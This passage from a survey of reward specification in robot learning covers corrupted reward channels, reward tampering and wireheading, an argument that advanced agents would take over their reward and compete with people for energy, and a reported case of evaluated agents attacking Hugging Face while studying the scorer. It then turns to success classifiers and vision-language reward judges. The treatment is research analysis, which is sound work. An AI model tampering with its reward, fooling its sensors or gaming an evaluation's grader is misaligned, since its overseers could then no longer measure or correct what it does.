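Suppose the shower gives a reading of 1 and baking a cake gives 0.2. The robot can explain these readings in at least two ways:

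| | Reading | True reward if the readings are right | True reward if the readings are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both explanations predict the same readings, so more experience can't help the robot choose between them. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards under the two explanations add up to 1 per step, so any increase in reward under one is an equal loss under the other.

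Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove an impossibility result about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew the true reward function from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function are possible, then any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have. No engineer would accept that premise, which allows even an instrument that reverses every reading. But the theorem shows that an agent can't learn the true goal from rewards alone without some assumption about how the instrument fails.

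Everitt and colleagues also considered environments that meet some natural assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They could still construct cases, with as few as two corrupt states, in which an agent loses almost all the reward it could have earned. With 100 states that might be corrupt and rewards of at most 1, the worst-case long-run loss is 0.99 per step.

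This holds even for an agent that treats its readings as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward, much like the robot in *Inverse Reward Design*. After exploring everywhere, such an agent usually settles on the state that seems best given its readings, and in the constructed cases that state is corrupt. These worst cases don't show how often a real robot would fail, but they do show that designing an agent to pursue the true reward can't make up for missing data.

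The way out is to get evidence about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of the shower only by standing in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, it could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose the agent can move freely between states, and at most q of them corrupt what it observes. They prove that it can learn every true reward in a finite expected number of steps if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

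- it can observe that state's reward from a place known to be free of corruption, or
- it can observe that reward from more than 2q different places.

The first condition could describe a laboratory where someone carefully reviews recordings of what the robot did elsewhere. The second works by majority vote. If at most one place gives wrong readings, three places are enough, because at least two will give the correct reading.

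Both conditions assume that errors depend on where the agent is. That assumption fits a short circuit, but not a mistake that all the observers share. Three cameras running the same detector might all accept the cup behind the box as a success, and the majority vote would then repeat the error. Everitt and colleagues note that mistakes by the supervisor probably need different assumptions. If the people reviewing the recordings misunderstand the task, extra viewpoints won't correct the misunderstanding.

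Where richer data isn't available, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all states with readings above a threshold. A random choice among many good states will usually miss a corrupt one, whereas an agent that always picks the highest reading will go to a corrupt state if that state has the highest reading. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the earlier assumptions about the environment hold, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step.

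But that guarantee holds only if many states have high true rewards. In a task like making a bed, an untrained robot might find more ways to fool the detector than to succeed, so choosing at random among high-scoring states would mostly select failures. Real robots also usually can't earn rewards by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version for such tasks, but it requires estimating the value of every policy, which they describe as unsuitable for practical use.

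### Bad definitions, fooled sensors and altered channels

The corrupted-reward model covers failures that need different repairs. In an experiment that Everitt and colleagues cite, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. This failure was a specification gap, because the game counted the points correctly but points were a poor definition of racing well.

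The shower example is different because the reward rule may be sensible while the sensor gives a wrong reading. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, which caused the reward model to score it wrongly. This error was in the measurement, and a second camera at another angle might have revealed it.

An agent could also alter the process that produces the reward, for example by rewriting the file that stores its score. Researchers call this reward tampering, and some use "wireheading" for an agent that takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. Once the agent has done this, its reward no longer depends on the task. Improving the rule or the camera then won't help unless the agent also loses access to the file.

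These categories overlap. A robot that moves a box in front of a cup gives the camera a misleading view, and one that smears paint on the lens arguably alters the channel, but both actions just change what the camera records. Skalse and colleagues find the distinction imprecise for another reason. If the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could penalise them in the same way as a spill. In practice, detecting those effects would require another instrument, which the agent might also be able to tamper with.

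One way to remove an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function, without having to detect the rewriting, is what Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call current-RF (reward function) optimisation in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. When the agent compares plans, it scores each imagined future with the reward function it has now. Suppose one plan is to tidy the kitchen, and another is to leave it dirty and rewrite the function so that it always returns 1. An agent that counts the rewards it expects to receive would give both plans a high score. An agent that uses its current function would give the second plan a low score, because that function gives no reward for a dirty kitchen.

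This protects the reward function but not the information it uses. If the current function rewards the agent whenever the camera image looks tidy, the agent would still earn a reward by hanging a picture of a tidy kitchen in front of the lens.

### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to interfere with its reward even if people could measure everything they cared about. Cohen introduces the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the goal is easy to define and measure. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.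 The agent must learn from experience how its actions affect that number.

From what the agent has seen, the reward could be either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The two are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent could test whether its reward depends on the number the box shows or the number the camera sees by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the reward must depend on what the camera sees. An agent that plans far ahead has a strong reason to try this, because the test takes only a few steps and could lead to the maximum reward at every step afterwards. People meant the reward as a message about the world, but Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by sending the message, rather than by what it said about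 the world.

A popular account of the argument, republished by Startup Daily, adds that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because something could always damage the camera, such as an asteroid or a person trying to intervene, and more energy could always reduce that risk. As it states, this conclusion also assumes that an agent could gain so much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. Someone could reject both assumptions and still accept that the agent would hold up the card.

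In the interview, Cohen also explains why people can't simply tell the agent in words to make the world better. An algorithm that chooses actions based on observations and rewards has no obvious way to take in such an instruction. Language models have weakened this point, since they take written instructions as input. But developers still use rewards to train them to follow those instructions, so the question of what the agent learns from its rewards remains.

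Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem but have concerns about all of them. One is to build myopic agents, which maximise reward only over a short period and so gain less from a long project to secure the camera. Another is to train agents to imitate people instead of maximising a reward.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

The magic-box argument concerns an idealised agent that learns what its reward depends on and then plans to get as much of it as possible. In an essay first published in 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce an agent like this. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. In its simplest form, the adjustment after an action is

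change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the policy's neural network, α is a small step size and G is the return that followed the action. The last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. A high return therefore makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The return scales the change, but the policy need not represent the return or try to obtain it.

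Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot may learn that the button controls its training. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, and pressing the button doesn't put rubbish in the bin. A robot that has learned to value clearing rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change how the robot behaves in future.

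Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not eventually produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal also rewards it for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people mainly care about other things.

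There are also proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, which could include pressing the button. Turner answers that these proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent would do. But he accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

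Given this concession, the robot in the cup example can learn the wrong behaviour without seeking reward. If it happens to leave the cup behind the box and receives a 1, the update makes it more likely to do so again. Turner's argument therefore applies only to interventions that the agent has never tried but could work out in advance, such as holding a card in front of a camera, and not to errors that it can find by chance during training. An agent is more likely to attempt such interventions if training has made it more like Cohen's planner than Turner's rubbish collector.

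Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, reasoning about reward could help with all of them and so become stronger than the habits specific to each task. He also says he hasn't analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Many of the most capable agents today start that way and then train on a wide range of tasks.

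*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR in August, examined OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It found that the agents seemed more interested in understanding the evaluation's automatic scorer than in stealing the answers. This makes it hard to assume that trained agents will ignore how people grade them. However, the agents may have pursued a high score because they saw passing the evaluation as their task, rather than because they valued the score for its own sake.

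## Can examples of success replace a hand-written reward?

Most people can photograph a cup standing upright on a shelf, even if they could not write a program that recognises one. In one line of robotics research, the user supplies such images of the finished task, and a neural network called a success classifier learns from them. The classifier takes an image and returns the probability that the task is done, which becomes the robot's reward.

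### Turning photographs into a reward

Let s be the robot's camera image, and let y = 1 mean that the task is done. The usual reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output:

r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s)

A probability of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9, 0.01 gives −4.6 and 0.9 gives −0.1. A robot that moves from 0.001 to 0.01 is still almost certainly failing, but its reward rises by 2.3. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as a robot approaches its goal, so the classifier can also guide the robot as a shaping bonus would.

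The smoothness isn't guaranteed, because a neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in the image. Singh and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on blended images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image had the label 0.7. In simulation, this helped the robot greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt its performance at pushing a mug.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of these rewards corresponds to the chance that the task is done at every step. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that this suits a continuous task such as balancing on a unicycle. They derive a different formula for a robot that only has to reach a place once. The user therefore still has to decide when and how often success should happen.

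Training a classifier requires images of failure as well as success, and the right failures are hard to choose. The simplest method is to record the robot moving at random, label those images as failures, train the classifier once and leave it fixed. Suppose every photograph of the cup on the shelf also shows the gripper beside the shelf, where random movement almost never takes it. The classifier can then separate the two sets almost perfectly by checking whether the gripper is near the shelf, and it would score very well on a test of similar images.

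During training, the robot would soon learn to hold its empty gripper beside the shelf. Neither set of images included that scene, so the classifier never learned to reject it. This is a repeatable error, like the one with the cup hidden behind the box in the previous section. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier can avoid the problem only if its failure images cover every situation the robot might reach.

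### Using the robot's own behaviour as failures

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), keeps updating the failures. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies images of the finished task.
2. The robot acts, and the system records what its camera sees.
3. The classifier trains on the user's images, labelled as successes, and the robot's images, all labelled as failures.
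4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward from the updated classifier.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

If the robot starts holding its empty gripper beside the shelf, that scene soon appears among the failures and the reward for it falls. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

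The method also labels the robot's real successes as failures, which looks like a mistake. To see why it can still work, let P be the share of the user's images that show a given scene and Q the share of the robot's images that show it. When the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its ideal output is

P / (P + Q)

Suppose that all the user's images show an upright cup, and that the robot has produced one in 10% of its own.

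| Scene | P | Q | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright on the shelf | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Empty gripper beside the shelf | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the robot later always succeeds, the output for an upright cup falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, but every other scene still gets 0. The classifier ranks success highest throughout, although its output is no longer the probability of success. Fu and colleagues correct for this by including the policy's action probabilities in the classifier's formula.

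The calculation assumes plenty of example images. With only ten, a network might memorise them and reject every other image of an upright cup. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 examples per task. In three simulations, they compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Average final distance from the goal | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
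|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. These distances don't show whether the robot fooled the classifier or got no useful guidance from it. VICE also beat the true reward on two tasks, probably because that reward was sparse and VICE provided more guidance. Each average covers only five runs, and the results for the four-legged robot varied widely.

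### Asking a person about the best-looking attempts

Few users would take 10,000 photographs to teach a robot one task. Singh and colleagues wanted to start with far fewer, so their system collects labels from the user during training. At regular intervals it shows the user one image, and the user marks whether the task is done. The researchers call this reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ.

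The system asks about the image, among those collected since its last question, that the classifier rates most likely to show success. A more common rule is to ask about the image whose classification is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They wanted to stop the robot from exploiting false positives, and only a highly rated image can be a false positive. The robot also seeks out highly rated states, so correcting one error there can affect much of its later behaviour.

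This rule is less suited to finding successes the classifier has missed. If a robot puts a book in a slot that none of the examples show, the classifier may rate the image low and the user may never see it.

After each answer, RAQ adds the labelled image to the training set and updates the classifier. But the user labels only a few dozen images out of tens of thousands, and RAQ's classifier learns nothing from the rest. VICE uses all the images as examples of failure but never gains a new example of success. Singh and colleagues combined the two methods as VICE-RAQ, which adds an image to the examples of success when the user answers yes. If the user answers no, it adds nothing, because the image is already among the failures.

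They also changed VICE so it could learn from stored experience. The original version needed fresh data after every update, which could mean millions of steps, far too many for a real robot.

### Pushing, draping and shelving

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm whose only view of the task was an 84-by-84-pixel colour image. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth smoothly over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 images of success for each task, and the researchers tested each trained policy 10 times.

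| | Pushing | Draping | Shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Training time | About 1.5 hours | About 4 hours | About 3 hours |
| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Success: VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success: RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Success: VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Success: fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The user labelled less than half a percent of the steps. Either part of VICE-RAQ was enough on its own for draping, but neither worked reliably on its own for the other two tasks.

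The gap between VICE-RAQ and the fixed classifier in the final trials is too large to be luck. The exact success rates are much less certain, because a policy that succeeds only 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing 10 trials in a row. In simulation, where the researchers trained each method five times per task, both RAQ and VICE varied a lot from run to run, so retraining them on the real robot might have changed which did better at pushing or shelving.

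For draping, the researchers also tried a simple hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its correct final position. The robot moved the gripper straight there and earned nearly the maximum reward, but left the cloth undraped. A straight path can't drape the cloth, because the result depends on how the fabric falls along the way. This policy also had no camera, so the comparison changed both the reward and the robot's input. But adding a camera alone would probably not have helped, since the reward was already close to its maximum.

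A reward based on the gripper's position can work when the object is rigid and the robot holds it firmly. Luo and colleagues used one to train a robot to insert a component into a circuit board, where the gripper's position determines the component's position. They used image classifiers instead for routing a flexible cable and moving a loose object between bins.

A classifier can also accept more than one outcome as success. The shelf had several open slots, and the examples included books in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. If the reward had measured similarity to a single goal photograph, the robot would have had to carry the book to the slot in the photograph, even when another slot was closer.

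### Learning without resets

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, someone still had to return the mug, cloth or book to its starting position. Zhu and colleagues wanted a robot to learn unattended, using its own camera and a classifier trained with VICE, without anyone resetting the scene. They first used their simulated three-fingered hand to test which of these conditions caused problems.

The table gives the approximate number of samples the hand needed to bring its average error in training below 0.15. An object at the right angle but 3.75 cm from its target has an error of 0.15, as does one in the right place but turned by 27°.

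| | True reward, with resets | Learned reward, with resets | True reward, no resets | Learned reward, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 200,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images | 800,000 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The hand still reached the threshold with a learned reward, without resets, or under both conditions when it learned from exact positions, though it learned more slowly, but when it learned from camera images, either condition alone was enough to prevent this. A method that works with a learned reward in one experiment and without resets in another may therefore fail on a real robot that faces both conditions at once.

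Without resets, poor policies still had a low error in training, because the best action once the object is at its target is to leave it there. If the hand takes 10,000 steps to move the object into place and holds it there for the next 90,000, the error is low for 90% of training, but the hand has done the task only once. Resets force the robot to practise from the positions where it will later need to succeed.

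Earlier researchers had trained a second policy to bring the robot back to one starting state. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives the robot too little variety. In their hardest simulated task, the results depended heavily on which starting state they chose. They instead alternate the main policy with a perturbation controller meant to create unfamiliar situations, from which the main policy must then complete the task.

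The controller needs a reward for unfamiliarity, which the system can compute without any information about the task. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict those numbers. The second network's error shrinks for images that appear often in its training and stays large for new ones, so the error can serve as the reward.

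To make learning from images easier, Zhu and colleagues used a variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which another network can rebuild it. The policy works with these numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In simulation, only the full system did well at turning a valve, sliding beads along a rod and moving a loose object, though simpler versions were good enough for the easier tasks.

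On the real hand, the researchers tested only the valve and the beads, and they left out the autoencoder. These results therefore support the perturbation controller but provide little evidence about the compression. The user supplied 200 images per task, which took less than an hour to collect, and then left the robot to train, sometimes overnight.

The trained policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while policies trained with VICE alone failed from most of them. On the bead task, Zhu and colleagues report a success rate above 80% after about 20 hours, compared with 10% for random movement. They also say that one task was going well after 5 hours and the other after 17, but their main text and appendix disagree about which.

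The robot had no separate instrument to measure training progress, so the researchers saved policies at regular intervals and tested them afterwards. They placed the beads by hand in each starting arrangement and checked whether the beads ended within 2 cm of their targets. Although a classifier supplied the reward, people still had to spend time measuring success. In an account of the project for general readers, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system was largely limited to a small workspace and fairly simple tasks.

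### What the user still has to decide

With these methods, the user photographs successful outcomes instead of programming a reward, and doesn't need to know how to do the task. Someone who has never controlled a robot arm can put a mug on a coaster, take pictures and answer 25 yes-or-no questions. The answers can also settle borderline cases the user hadn't considered, such as a mug that overlaps the edge of the coaster.

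The user still specifies the task, but does so by choosing images. If every photograph shows the same red mug, the classifier can't learn from them whether a blue one would count. The user also has to be able to produce the result before the robot can, which is easy for placing a mug on a coaster but much harder for a repair that nobody on site knows how to make.

Accidental differences between the two sets of images can also mislead the classifier. Suppose the user takes all the photographs in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon. VICE labels the afternoon images as failures, so its classifier could learn to recognise the light instead of the mug. The robot would then receive a low reward whatever it did. A query could help by adding a successful afternoon image, but only if the classifier rated that image highly enough for the user to see it.

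### What a picture of the result leaves out

A picture of a mug on a coaster doesn't show how hard the robot pushed it or what it knocked over outside the frame. At 84 pixels across, it probably wouldn't show a hairline crack either. If the task is to stir a sauce gently for ten minutes, the pot may look the same after two minutes of stirring as after ten, and a classifier that receives only the final image would then have to give both attempts the same reward.

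Photographs of finished results don't fully specify what the user wants if the user cares about force, damage or how the task is done. Adding more photographs won't help, because none of them contain the missing information.

Engineers sometimes limit a robot's force without using the reward. Luo and colleagues' circuit-board robot could bend fragile pins if it pressed too hard. Its low-level controller works like a spring that pulls the arm towards a target position, so the force grows with the arm's distance from the target. The researchers capped that distance, which limited the force whatever the policy's output. The policy could then learn from a simple reward for success because the controller enforced the limit. This works well for a limit that engineers can state in advance, but "stir gently" is harder to turn into a cap on one number.

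A classifier could instead receive video, force readings or the robot's actions. The user would then have to provide demonstrations of the task done well from start to finish, which Singh and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid.

### What robot learning has kept

Plain success classifiers are still in use. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that can train a classifier for each task in advance and give a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. In 1 to 2.5 hours, the robots learned tasks such as assembling a timing belt, usually with near-perfect success rates.

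*PAKT* (2026) uses the same method for four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module into a computer. Each task has its own classifier, and the reward is 1 when its output exceeds 0.85. In the instructions in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a person operates the arm and presses one key to label frames as successes and another to label them as failures. The trained classifier then detects when an attempt has succeeded and triggers the reset.

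In *WoVR+* (2026), the robot practises in video generated by a learned model, and a fixed classifier checks the images for success. The classifier's input doesn't include actions, joint positions or earlier frames, so it has the same blind spots as the classifiers of 2019. Once it detects success in one frame, the attempt keeps that reward, so a single error can reward a failure. If each frame of a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a success, a 200-frame failure would earn the reward about 18% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

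These systems have mostly dropped VICE's constant updating, even though fixed classifiers failed every real-robot task in Singh and colleagues' tests. Luo and colleagues included VICE as an option in the SERL software, but reported results with ordinary classifiers. This is probably partly because people now help in other ways. Most of the systems use demonstrations, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary. HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 of them, and a person can take control when the robot goes wrong. This keeps the robot closer to situations covered by the classifier's training data. The newer classifiers are also trained on failed attempts at the task, which are more informative than random movement.

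A simpler form of learning without manual resets is still in use. In SERL, one policy moved an object from the right bin to the left, and another moved it back, each with its own classifier. Luo and colleagues report that the two policies trained in 105 minutes and succeeded in all 100 trials. They still describe both resets and reward specification as open problems, and few tasks are as easy to undo as this one.

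The comparison at the heart of VICE has found a different use. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell the robot's successful attempts from its failed ones. At each step, the robot receives

reward for success + λ × log(P / Q)

Here P is how often the current state and action occur at that step in successful attempts, Q is how often they occur in failed ones, and λ sets the weight of the guidance. If a movement is four times as common in successes as in failures, the logarithm is about 1.4. The method caps this term so that a very rare movement can't produce a very large reward. Tsao and colleagues prove that the added guidance leaves the best policy unchanged in an environment without randomness, a condition that real robots don't strictly meet.

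VICE has to treat the robot's successes as failures because it has no information about which attempts succeeded. Tsao and colleagues sort the attempts correctly to train the classifier that guides the robot. On the real robot, a person judges which attempts succeeded. When the researchers deliberately mixed successes into the failures in one simulated task, the robot learned more slowly. On a real arm, their method reached success rates above 80% on all three tasks, including opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the person's judgments as the only reward, the robot failed to improve on two of the three.

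Researchers are also trying to replace the separate classifiers with one model that can judge many tasks. They still lack examples of failure, because most collections of robot recordings contain mainly successes. *RoboReward* (2026) creates these examples by pairing a successful recording with the wrong instruction or by cutting it off before the robot finishes.

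## How well do general vision-language models judge a robot's success?

A success classifier covers one task, so a robot with a hundred tasks needs a hundred sets of photographs. A single vision-language model might be able to judge all hundred tasks. The user would supply a video of the attempt and an instruction, such as "put the cup upright on the shelf", and the model would return a verdict or a score. These models learn from huge numbers of captioned images from the internet, so they can often recognise a cup and a shelf without any photographs from the user.

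A general vision-language model could replace the separate instrument for each task. Someone would still have to decide what counts as success, because the instruction given to the model would replace the written reward, and it can be ambiguous. For example, "on the shelf" doesn't specify whether a cup hanging over the edge counts.

### From a video to a number

The simplest design is to ask a model zero-shot, meaning without training it for this particular job. The model receives a few frames and the instruction, then answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. Developers can also train a model to score new robot videos using ones that already have scores.

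*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that compute how similar the robot's situation is to a description of the task. Similarity can be hard to turn into a usable number. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tried RoboCLIP, which compares a video of an attempt with a video of a demonstration. Its raw scores for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by a factor of up to about a thousand.

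Another design compares two attempts, so it needs no fixed scale. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model this way. In its own tests, a smaller model from *RoboReward*, which scores each attempt from 1 to 5, confused mediocre attempts with successful ones more often than Robometer did. But the better of two attempts may still be a failure, so a robot that has to detect when to stop also needs a cut-off for success.

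Other models estimate progress at every frame, either as a percentage or as the number of time steps left until the goal. A demonstration automatically provides labels for the number of steps left. If it reaches the goal at step 100, the frame at step 30 gets the label 70. A model could learn to score successful videos well just from the order of the frames. Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames so that the model has to rely on what each one shows.

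### Failures made from successes

*RoboReward* makes its failed examples by changing the instruction of a successful recording or cutting the video short. Its scores run from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion), and every successful demonstration starts with a 5.

Changing the instruction can lower the score for the same video. GPT-5 mini describes what happens in the video and plans four instructions that it would satisfy to different degrees. Another language model, Qwen3, writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them. For example, if the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the attempt would deserve partial credit for the instruction "put the pepper on the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, but no credit for "clean the pot".

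The researchers also used RoboArena, a collection of robot tests in which failures occurred naturally and human evaluators scored the robot's progress. They trained two models on about 45,000 scored attempts and tested them, along with 20 others, on 2,831 more. A model's error is the average distance between its score and the label. A model that is one level off on two thirds of attempts and right on the rest has an error of about 0.67. If all five levels were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

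| Model | Average error, all subsets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The general models in this test date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. Accuracy also varied widely with the setting. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one subset and 1.37 on another.

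The extra training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.23 overall but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the test episodes but counts as just one subset in the overall average. The failures in the other subsets come from the same process that made the training failures. Leaving the manufactured failures out of the 4B model's training raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena (0.806 to 0.797).

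*RoboReward* treats this as evidence that RoboArena's natural failures are too narrow to learn from alone, since they all come from one type of robot. It could also mean that manufactured failures mainly teach a model to recognise other manufactured failures.

A more recent benchmark, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), gives some support to the second explanation. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and keeps each source's original outcome labels. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model, and worse than the models they started from. Detecting failure is simpler than giving a score from 1 to 5, so the two benchmarks don't directly contradict each other. Still, specialised training seems to transfer poorly to other people's robots.

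The labels in *RoboReward*'s test set also depend partly on a model. One person reviewed each example and rejected any with a wrong score, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it. Those reasons may have influenced borderline decisions, which could help explain why GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5. Rejecting doubtful examples also makes the test videos cleaner than those a robot produces in training.

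### Model scores against human rewards

*RoboReward* then used the scores to train a real robot arm to pull out a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel. Each run started from the same policy, which rarely succeeded, and trained it for 6,000 steps. The reward came either from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, or from one of the two models, which gave scores from 1 to 5. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

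| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B clearly gave the robot useful rewards to learn from, without anyone labelling its attempts. Twenty trials are too few to establish how far the model fell short of the person. On the monkey task, the difference between 15 successes and 10 could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 10 and 2 probably isn't.

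A person would immediately spot some of Gemini's errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When asked to describe the failed drawer attempt, the model correctly listed the objects on the table, including a can of green beans. It then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which the video didn't clearly show. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens when a robot opens a drawer.

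Navasardyan and colleagues similarly found that the reasoning of the models they tested leaned towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. In a reward, this bias is more damaging than a bias towards predicting failure, because a robot can learn to repeat whatever looks ambiguous.

### Putting a lid on a pot

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg. Qwen3-VL, used as a zero-shot judge, gave a reward at every step. Over five training runs, the rewards rose but the robot never completed the task.

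Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. It needs a few demonstrations and a label for when each one reaches success:

1. The system cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments.
2. The judge decides whether each clip shows the finished task.
3. A second model looks at some of the judge's mistakes and writes a new instruction.
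4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, then repeats the process, for 100 rounds in all.

The score for an instruction is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Wrongly accepting one more unfinished clip in a hundred therefore lowers the score as much as rejecting every finished clip. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. The researchers ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

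A real Franka arm started with a lid in its gripper and had to place it on a pot. The original instruction was to cover the pot with the lid. The new one requires the lid to rest stably on the pot and cover the opening, with the gripper no longer touching the lid.

With the original instruction, the judge produced many false positives and the robot learned a much weaker policy. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was about 20% higher with the rewritten instruction. Averaged over three runs, the robot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success.

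That test, however, checks only the position of the robot's hand, which must end within 2.5 cm of a target in each horizontal direction and 3.5 cm vertically. The researchers used this test both as the "true" reward and to measure the results. It is a reasonable substitute for checking the lid as long as the robot keeps hold of the lid and nobody moves the pot, but an empty hand in the right place would also count as a success. The test also doesn't check whether the hand lets go of the lid, which the rewritten instruction requires. The result therefore shows that the judge's rewards could guide the hand to the right position, but it is weaker evidence about how often the lid ended up properly on the pot.

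Some of the rewritten instructions barely resemble how a person would describe the task. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the judge interpreted the images. Another, for closing a box, doesn't mention the lid and accepts any final frame in which the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. Robots trained with different instructions for this task reached similar success rates, so these odd descriptions worked in the scenes that produced them. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could fail if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

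### Rewards for a different box or camera

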